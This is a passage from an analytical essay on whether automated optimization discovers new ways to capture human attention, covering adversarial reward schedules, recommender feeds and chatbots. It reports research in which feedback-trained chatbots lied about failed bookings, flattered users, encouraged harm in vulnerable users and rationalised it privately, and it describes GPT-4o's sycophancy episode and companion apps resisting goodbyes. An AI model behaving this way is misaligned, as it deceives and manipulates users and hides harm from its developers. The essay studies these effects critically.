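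2. They trained a second program, which they call the adversary, against this network, and rewarded it when the network behaved as they wanted.
3. They tried the finished adversary on new players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In the first game, a player chose between two squares 100 times and each time saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, and it tried to make the player favour one of them, the target. Someone who clicked either square every time would collect 25 rewards, so the target was no better than the other.

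In the second game, players pressed the space bar when they saw a common symbol and did nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary tried to cause mistakes, and it controlled only when the rare symbols appeared. These made up a tenth of the 350 symbols. The adversary received no information about how a particular player was doing.

The third game had ten rounds. In each, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much of the tripled amount to return. They trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as it could and another to make the two sides' earnings equal.

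| Game | Players behind the model | Players tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference |
| Rare symbols | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes per player, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Investment, maximum profit | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than an opponent that repaid at random |
| Investment, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments |

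All four differences were statistically significant, though two extra mistakes in 350 is a modest effect.

### Would a psychologist have recognised the strategies?

In the two-square task, the adversary first rewarded the target square steadily and then only now and then, which kept players choosing it while saving rewards for later. It placed the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to click there, so most of them went unseen. If a player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Simulated players who tended to try the other square once and go straight back got nothing there, because the adversary put the reward on the next trial, after they had left.

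The profit-seeking investment partner repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last. The fair version aimed to equalize earnings. If a player invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left each side with 20. In the symbol game, the adversary moved rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have made players more alert.

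Much of this is familiar. Skinner's work on reinforcement schedules covers the occasional rewards, and the investment strategy resembles that of a fraudster who pays early investors well before disappearing. Psychologists have studied lapses in long, dull tasks since the 1940s, when they tested how long radar operators could stay alert. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the strategies as "distilled, implicit generalizations" of known cognitive biases, although they leave a detailed comparison to later work. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues examined the square game with a simpler model and found that the adversary had changed how the model responded to unrewarded choices but not to rewards. That fits a strategy that works largely by making one square seem unrewarding.

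A design can easily look familiar in hindsight, so it is more useful to know what people would have designed themselves. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), the source of the 484 players' data, describes a contest in which anyone could design a reward schedule for the square game under the same rules. In its example, a psychologist working by rule of thumb might put the target's rewards first and the other square's last, because first impressions count. Against a simulated learner, this schedule produced a preference of only 55%, compared with 64% for a fixed schedule that software had optimized for that learner and 70% for an adaptive one.

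Entrants did much better than the rule of thumb when they considered how real people play. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of two neuroscientists who entered together, explains that they expected people not to switch squares right after a reward, and used this to hide the other square's payouts. Their schedule achieved about 64%. The adversary hides rewards in a similar way, but the pair probably had the idea before Dezfouli and colleagues published theirs, since the 2019 call gave entrants four months.

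*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an adaptive entry that reached 69.8%, almost exactly the adversary's score. Colleagues who tried the researchers' schedules kept saying they had "figured out the logic", and the researchers concluded that people enjoy a pattern they can follow. Unlike a slot machine, which pays out unpredictably, their entry spaced the target's rewards at regular intervals that slowly lengthened from one trial to four. It suspended the pattern whenever a player strayed.

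Accounts of the contest disagree about the winner. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) gives first place to a schedule built on CATIE, a psychological model that combines several known tendencies in how people learn from experience. *Behind RaCaS* ranks its own adaptive entry first. Fixed and adaptive schedules competed in separate tracks, which may explain the difference. On either account, people who had studied the game matched the search's results, as far as separate experiments with different players can be compared.

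The adversary rediscovered its tactics independently, without being shown a psychology textbook or a fraudster's methods. The tactics were also specific to human players. An adversary trained against a standard learning formula produced a preference of only 58% in the network fitted to people.

The adversary could exploit only the habits that the network had learned from people's ordinary play, so it would miss weaknesses that appear only in unusual conditions. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the network's predictions get worse as the adversary pushes it into unfamiliar situations.

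None of these strategies is an attention exploit, because each game had a fixed length. But researchers could easily adapt the method by letting players leave at any time and rewarding the adversary for each extra round they played.

### Chatbots rewarded for a thumbs-up

The adversary had a handful of moves on each turn, while a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write any sentence. That gives an optimizer many more options to search. Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on users' ratings because users supply them for free.

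In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a language model on user ratings. They let a small, safety-trained model from Meta talk to users, collected approving and disapproving ratings, trained it to produce more of what had earned approval, and repeated the cycle. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, because exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot trained this way would raise ethical problems.

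The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, which failed out of their sight. The chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
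- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

In some runs, only 2% of the therapist chatbot's simulated users would reward encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible.

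An example with invented numbers shows why ratings favour a chatbot that encourages only susceptible users. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, that sensible advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, and that encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice satisfies 79.0% of users, and one that always encourages satisfies 11.6%. One that encourages only susceptible users and gives everyone else sensible advice satisfies 80.2%, so a developer who looked at the average would rate it slightly better than the chatbot that always gives sensible advice.

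Despite their harmful behaviour, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Extra safety training improved the scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers let the therapist model write out its reasoning in private, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

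The simulation shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward bad advice, but not how many real users do so or how strongly. The experiment measured approval within one or two exchanges, so it doesn't establish that anyone would have talked to the chatbot for longer. Training over conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the harmful behaviour much worse.

### GPT-4o's four days of flattery

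OpenAI used a similar reward to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. The company's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had already admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

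OpenAI had chances to stop the release. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and some expert testers thought the new version "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it, and later called this the wrong decision. The model generated the flattering replies, and ratings and other reward signals reinforced them, but management chose to release it after the A/B test.

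Some observers suspected a different cause, and MacStories pointed to reports of a change in the system prompt, the written instructions that a company attaches to every conversation. OpenAI attributes the problem to training and says it edited the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the harm before the full withdrawal. If so, instructions could suppress much of a habit that training had strengthened. But the company changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so the ratings' exact contribution is unknown.

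The episode also raises a concern about the European Commission's proposal for TikTok, since training on explicit ratings may still have favoured replies that people wouldn't endorse later. OpenAI did not report whether the flattery lengthened conversations. It could easily have shortened them, since many users found it irritating.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers used a GPT model to play the user, and had it chat naturally and then say goodbye. They started each conversation afresh so that an app's memory of one wouldn't affect the next, and collected 200 replies from each app. Two people sorted the 1,200 replies and developed a list of six manipulation tactics. In one, the chatbot carries on as though the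 user had never said goodbye.

These tactics are the closest thing in this section to an attention exploit, because the apps use them when a person has just decided to leave. But in this part of the research, software sent the farewells, so the replies are evidence of what the apps do, not of how long people stay.

The replies also can't show where the behaviour came from. There are at least three plausible sources:

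- The company may have written something like "keep the user talking" into the app's instructions, in which case the tactic is a designed exploit.
- It may have trained the model on ratings or session length, in which case the tactic could be a surfaced one.
- The model may simply be imitating people. A clingy lover in a novel ignores goodbyes too, and a chatbot that plays a lover has probably learned from many novels.

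Someone with access to an app could separate these explanations by sending the same goodbyes to the model before and after training on user behaviour, each time with and without the company's instructions. If the model ignores goodbyes before that training and without the instructions, imitation is enough to explain the tactic. If it ignores them only after the training, the training is the likelier cause.

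### Copying or searching

The same distinction applies to the flattering chatbots. Language models learn to write from human text, which contains flattery, sales talk, excuses and lies. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the model agreed with users' politics too readily even before any of them had rated it. Their training method samples the model's own replies and reinforces those that earn approval, so it mostly selects among behaviors the model learned from human writing. Even the switch from lying about a booking to discouraging it resembles what a clerk does when he can't find an item and tells the customer she wouldn't like it.

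Copying alone can't explain why the therapist model changed its advice for one user in fifty, since the safety-trained model it started from mostly gave both those users and the rest sound advice. It learned from the ratings which users to encourage. Fitting the advice to the user in this way was new, but it resembles an old skill, since confidence tricksters have always chosen their victims carefully. Here, though, nobody chose the victims, and the developer might never learn that there were any.

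On present evidence, these experiments produced no new kind of exploit. The chatbot results are weak evidence about what automated search could find, though, because the simulated users were also language models. They rewarded what their training text and prompts suggested a gullible person would reward. If people have a weakness that nobody has written about, a simulated user is unlikely to have it, and in that case a chatbot trained on simulated users could not find it.

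Training on real people would remove that restriction, and it is already happening. Williams and colleagues cite published accounts of companies that release a chatbot, collect users' responses and train it again. This process could by chance teach a chatbot a phrase or rhythm that works for reasons nobody understands. The companies would see it first, in logs that outsiders can't read, and might record it only as an improvement in user ratings.

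## What the cases share and how far recommenders count as evidence

None of the nine cases on the public record produced an attention exploit that was new in kind, though chatbot companies' private logs may eventually reveal one. The table compares the cases, and "form" and "fit" in its last column are the two lesser grades of novelty.

| Case | Proposer | Selector | On record before? | Tested effect | Novelty |
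|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | Inventors and game designers | Casino managers, players, regulators | Partly: Skinner had described near misses | Unpredictable rewards prolong play; near misses unproven | Form |
| Refreshing, likes, notifications | App designers | Users, rival developers, company targets | Yes, as reward schedules | More likes bring faster posting; time spent untested | Form |
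| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Interface designers | Site owners, streaming services | Autoplay yes, in television scheduling | Less viewing with autoplay off; scroll untested alone | Form |
| Sensational news | Printers and editors | Buyers and rival papers | These papers are the record | Stronger bodily reaction to bad news; reading time untested | Baseline |
| Tested headlines | Copywriters and journalists | Coupon counts, clicks, editors | Yes, by the 1920s | Wording changes clicks; reading time untested | Fit at most |
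| Children's video | Producers and uploaders | Attention tests, view counts, YouTube's recommender | Mostly | Some segments hold children's eyes; the strange mixtures untested | Form |
| Outrage in ranked feeds | Parties, publishers, users | Facebook's and Twitter's ranking software | Yes, by 1523 | More shares and replies; little change in time | Form, in how it spreads |
| Personalised feeds | Uploaders; software makes the match | Ranking software | The videos' appeal, yes; the matches, no | Ranking adds time; matching untested alone | Fit |
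| Systems trained on responses | Software | Software, from choices or ratings | Nearly all | Steers choices in games and wins simulated users' approval; time untested | Fit |

### Patterns and exceptions

People proposed the material in eight of the nine cases. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, described this division of labour to a US Senate committee in *Testimony for "Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism & Other Harmful Content"* (2021). She said that people's posts are the raw ingredients and algorithms decide who sees what and when. Software proposed its own moves only in the last case, where it either played very simple games or wrote sentences after learning from human writing.

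The type of novelty varies with whether a technique was aimed at everyone or at individual viewers. Designers who made one product for everybody came up with new forms, such as the virtual reel and the endless page, while new matches between a video and a viewer mostly needed software. In children's video and outrage, software did much of the selecting, but the novelty was still in form, and people supplied the forms. Uploaders combined popular formats, and users who complained about a post helped to spread it.

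The "tested effect" column is the weakest part of the table. Few of the experiments measured how long people stayed, and almost none measured whether people were later glad they had stayed. The best evidence on time concerns autoplay and ranking, and in both cases people may have enjoyed the extra minutes. A technique can also spread widely without working, as near misses may have done in Nevada. So the fact that a market or an algorithm selected a technique is only modest evidence that it exploits anybody.

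Human designers can produce effects they didn't plan, even without automated optimization. They built infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh to save people a click or a tap, but both also made it easier to keep going. So the fact that Facebook's engineers did not set out to reward hostility doesn't by itself show that their software discovered something.

Measurement surprised practitioners mostly by showing that devices they trusted were weaker than they thought. Copywriters liked headlines that asked questions, for example, but those headlines did worse in Upworthy's tests, which shortened the list of known exploits.

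### Eleven patterns from another list

Anyone choosing nine cases may choose ones that suit an argument, so a list that other people drew up for a different purpose gives a partial check. To help designers and regulators recognise harmful designs, Monge Roffarello and colleagues compiled eleven patterns from papers published between 2000 and June 2022. The origins below are inferences from the nine cases and general media history, and a question mark indicates a doubtful origin.

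| Pattern | What it does | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite Scroll | Loads more as the user scrolls | Designed? | People built it, but to save clicks |
| Casino Pull-to-refresh | Reloads at a swipe and may reveal something new | Designed? | Its inventor was saving space and a tap |
| Neverending Autoplay | Starts another video when one ends | Inherited? | Broadcasters ran shows together, but nobody has proved copying |
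| Guilty Pleasure Recommendations | Suggests what a viewer finds hard to resist | Surfaced | Software learned each viewer's temptations from behaviour |
| Disguised Ads and Recommendations | Makes promotions look like ordinary posts | Inherited | Newspapers printed advertisements that looked like articles |
| Recapture Notifications | Calls back a user who has left | Designed | Companies send them for that purpose |
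| Playing by Appointment | Penalises users who don't return at a set time | Designed? | *FarmVille*'s makers let unharvested crops lose value, but broadcasters already set the hour |
| Grinding | Demands repetition before a reward | Designed? | Game makers built it, but casinos already rewarded volume of play |
| Attentional Roach Motel | Makes leaving harder than joining | Designed | Facebook moved its logout button into a menu in 2010 |
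| Time Fog | Hides how much time has passed | Inherited? | Casinos are known for having no clocks; one paper describes it online |
| Fake Social Notifications | Invents or exaggerates friends' activity | Designed | Games sent messages in players' names |

Of the eleven cases, seven were designed, three inherited and one surfaced, with doubts about six. Pull-to-refresh is one of the doubtful cases. The review repeats a claim by the researchers Nontasil and Payne that animated refresh gestures on social networks are deliberately modelled on "one-armed bandits". Loren Brichter says he made the original gesture by moving a button into a scroll, which contradicts the claim for that version. A company that later added a suspenseful animation could still have had casinos in mind.

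Infinite scroll does not fit well into any of the three categories. People built it deliberately, but not to hold attention, and it did not come from an older medium or an algorithm. "Designed" is the closest label, but it suggests more intent than the evidence supports.

The ratio of one surfaced pattern in eleven is also a poor estimate of how common surfaced exploits are, because the review defines its patterns as ones that "a designer uses to exploit psychological vulnerabilities". An exploit without a designer doesn't easily fit that definition. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) similarly distinguishes deceptive patterns, which designers intend, from "anti-patterns", which are mistakes by designers who didn't know better. An effect that ranking software turned up and a company then kept fits neither category.

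The longer inventory in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* is limited in a different way. Researchers posing as teenagers recorded 583 instances of 63 designs on 17 platforms. They could see a countdown or a badge on the screen, but not why one video followed another.

Counting patterns also doesn't show how much each one matters. Monge Roffarello and colleagues report that in Lukoff's study of YouTube, people said in 77% of their descriptions of video recommendations that these reduced their sense of control, and in 23% that they supported it. According to *A Necessary Evil*, autoplay similarly weakened people's sense of control, while search and playlists helped them watch more deliberately. The single surfaced pattern may therefore take up more of people's time than several of the designed ones combined.

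### Those who draw the lesson, and those who doubt it

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) contains the best-known version of the argument from recommenders. In the passage that zachfreitasgroff quotes, Russell extends his claim about changed preferences to politics. He argues that people with extreme views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind, and that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism. "Not bad for a few lines of code," he writes, and he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

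Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the inventor of one version of infinite scroll, tell a similar story in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave shortly before GPT-4 launched. They call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and describe it as "curation AI", which selects content. The second contact is "creation AI", which generates it. Harris says that engineers were only trying to maximise engagement and that nobody intended the addiction, polarisation and fake news that followed. In a later interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the first system a "narrow misaligned AI".

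Harris and Raskin argue mainly about incentives. Companies raced for attention and are now racing to release AI, and Harris and Raskin think such a race ends badly unless somebody coordinates it. Their argument would hold even if every technique in every feed were a century old. Russell's passage depends more on what the software learned to do, but he doesn't claim there that the weaknesses were unknown. Readers can easily draw a stronger conclusion from both, that automated search finds weaknesses people have missed.

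In her *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Rachel Lanier (2026) rejects the idea that nobody intended the harm, saying that companies deliberately build and operate features that addict children. Both accounts can be partly right, because a company can deliberately set a target for minutes of use and leave designers, tests and software to find ways to meet it. The company then intends the target but not every technique.

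Research on AI manipulation supports a narrower claim, that influencing users could help a system meet its objective. The University of California research institute CITRIS announced that a Berkeley team had shown that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" preferences, beliefs and mood. The study was the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, but a reader of the announcement could easily take it as a finding about the feed on her phone.

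zachfreitasgroff agrees that a sophisticated enough system would change preferences but doubts that present ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain would be small beside the noise in the data and the benefit of simply showing her what she already likes. There is a further problem with using extreme posts as evidence. They attract clicks straight away, so a system would learn to show them even if they never changed anybody's mind.

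Other sceptics doubt that the software is remarkable. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan credits TikTok's success to its design and calls its recommender standard. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who studies the people who build recommenders, expressed a similar doubt to Tufts Now (2024). John Wihbey, a professor of media innovation, took the opposite view, telling Northeastern University that TikTok's secret is the algorithm, which "just seems to be able to hack into our brains". He was right to say "seems", because nobody outside the company has separated the effect of personal matching from that of the swipe.

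### What a familiar trick can prove

Both sides cite the same feeds, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why this settles little. Suppose that feeds have promoted 1,000 techniques in each of two worlds. In world A, search finds weaknesses that people can't find, and 100 of the techniques are truly new. In world B, search finds only what people already knew, so all 1,000 are old. In both worlds, historians look for precedents but miss those for 1% of the old techniques because archives have gaps.

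| What historians find | World A | World B | Chance of world A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technique is on record | 891 | 990 | 47% |
| No precedent | 109 | 10 | 92% |

The last column is the number in world A divided by the total for both worlds. If one technique, picked at random, turns out to be on record, the chance of world A is 891 out of 1,881, or 47%, so somebody who began undecided is still undecided. Outrage is a result of this kind, because a feed would resurface it in either world. A person already sure of either world can therefore read the Facebook documents and keep the same opinion.

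A technique with no precedent raises the chance of world A to 92%, and one well-established example would be stronger evidence than a dozen familiar techniques. But if historians missed one old technique in ten, the same finding would raise the chance only to 66%, because many techniques that seemed new would be old ones that nobody recorded.

A run of familiar techniques slowly adds up as evidence against world A. Four in a row would lower its probability to about 40% if the feeds were independent. They aren't, because their uploaders watched the same television and copy each other, so the real drop should be smaller.

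### Rediscovery without instruction

A defender of Russell's argument can reply that the calculation ignores how the software arrived at each familiar trick. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, for example, rediscovered old tactics, which is evidence that search can find human weaknesses without human help. Feeds provide much less evidence of this, because people wrote the angry posts and drew the strange cartoons.

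Software that can find old weaknesses won't necessarily find new ones. Ecologists estimate how many fish a pond holds by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting the pond again. If nearly every fish in the second net is marked, the pond probably holds few unmarked ones. The same reasoning applies to searches for weaknesses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a game has 100 ways to steer a player and people have recorded 50 of them. If a search picked ten at random, all ten would be recorded ones less than once in a thousand attempts. If searches kept finding only recorded tricks, the record would probably be close to complete, which is the opposite of what the defender wants to show.

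A psychologist and a program would both find strong, simple weaknesses first, so an overlap between their lists is weak evidence about weaknesses that are harder to find. Dezfouli and colleagues also used games that psychologists had built to study habits they already knew about. A fairer test would need a task that nobody had designed around a known bias.

### Systems that can propose

Another defence is that recommenders choose from what people upload, so their failure to invent anything is weak evidence about systems that can. A feed that can pass on only recorded tricks will pass on 1,000 old techniques in either of the two worlds, so examining those techniques can't show which world we are in.

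This defence is right about the most important difference between a feed and a chatbot, but anyone who says that feeds could never have invented an exploit cannot also use them as proof that search invents exploits. At most, feeds show what happens when software optimizes a bad target with old material, which was Harris and Raskin's point.

Feeds also do a little more than the defence implies. They choose the order of videos, which no uploader controls. And when thousands of uploaders vary a format and copy whatever gets views, people and software together crudely search through new material. This has happened on YouTube for many years, and the wrong-heads videos are among the strangest known results. The process has not produced a documented new mechanism, which is slight evidence against the idea that unknown weaknesses are common and easy to find.

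Go is a better precedent for the worry than any feed. Russell's *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (2023) describes his group's research on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player can beat them with an odd but legal style that would not trouble a human opponent. The researchers found this kind of weakness, which ordinary play had not revealed, by training another program, free to choose its own moves, to play against a strong one.

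Exploits are harder to search for in people than in Go programs. A program can play a million games against the same opponent without getting bored, learning from them or leaving. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore had to search against a model of their players, and a model has its limits. A chatbot company with many millions of users can run far more trials, though each user responds differently and the company has to care about complaints.

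In the same testimony, Russell expects language models to pick up goals from the text they imitate, such as a journalist's wish to keep the reader's attention. That would be inheritance, because the model would be copying people. Only what it learned later, from training on users' responses, could count as discovery.

### Exploits without names

People may also notice only the exploits they can put into words. Monge Roffarello and colleagues gave their patterns vivid everyday names, such as Time Fog, hoping that designers and the public would use them. A pattern that nobody can describe would be missing from any list like theirs.

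This is a good reason to distrust the count of one surfaced pattern in eleven, but it gives little reason to believe in hidden exploits, because names would be absent whether or not such exploits existed. The reply is useful only with a prediction of the effects a nameless exploit would have, such as people spending more time than they meant to and feeling more regret than the known techniques can explain.

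Researchers can measure such a gap without identifying its cause. Stanford HAI's *Your "For You" Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a study that compared X users' feeds with their stated personal values. As the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour, their feeds moved further from those values. In this case, the article offers a familiar explanation, that the algorithm misclassifies outrage as interest.

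To look for an exploit that nobody has named, a platform could remove the known devices from a random group's feeds by adding page breaks, turning off autoplay and notifications, and ranking hostile posts lower. It could then run the swapped-feed test on that group, giving half of them videos matched to somebody else. If the other half stayed much longer than they had planned and said the next day that they regretted it, the known devices would not explain the result. The cause might still be an old weakness, such as envy or loneliness, that the software had learned to exploit in each person separately.
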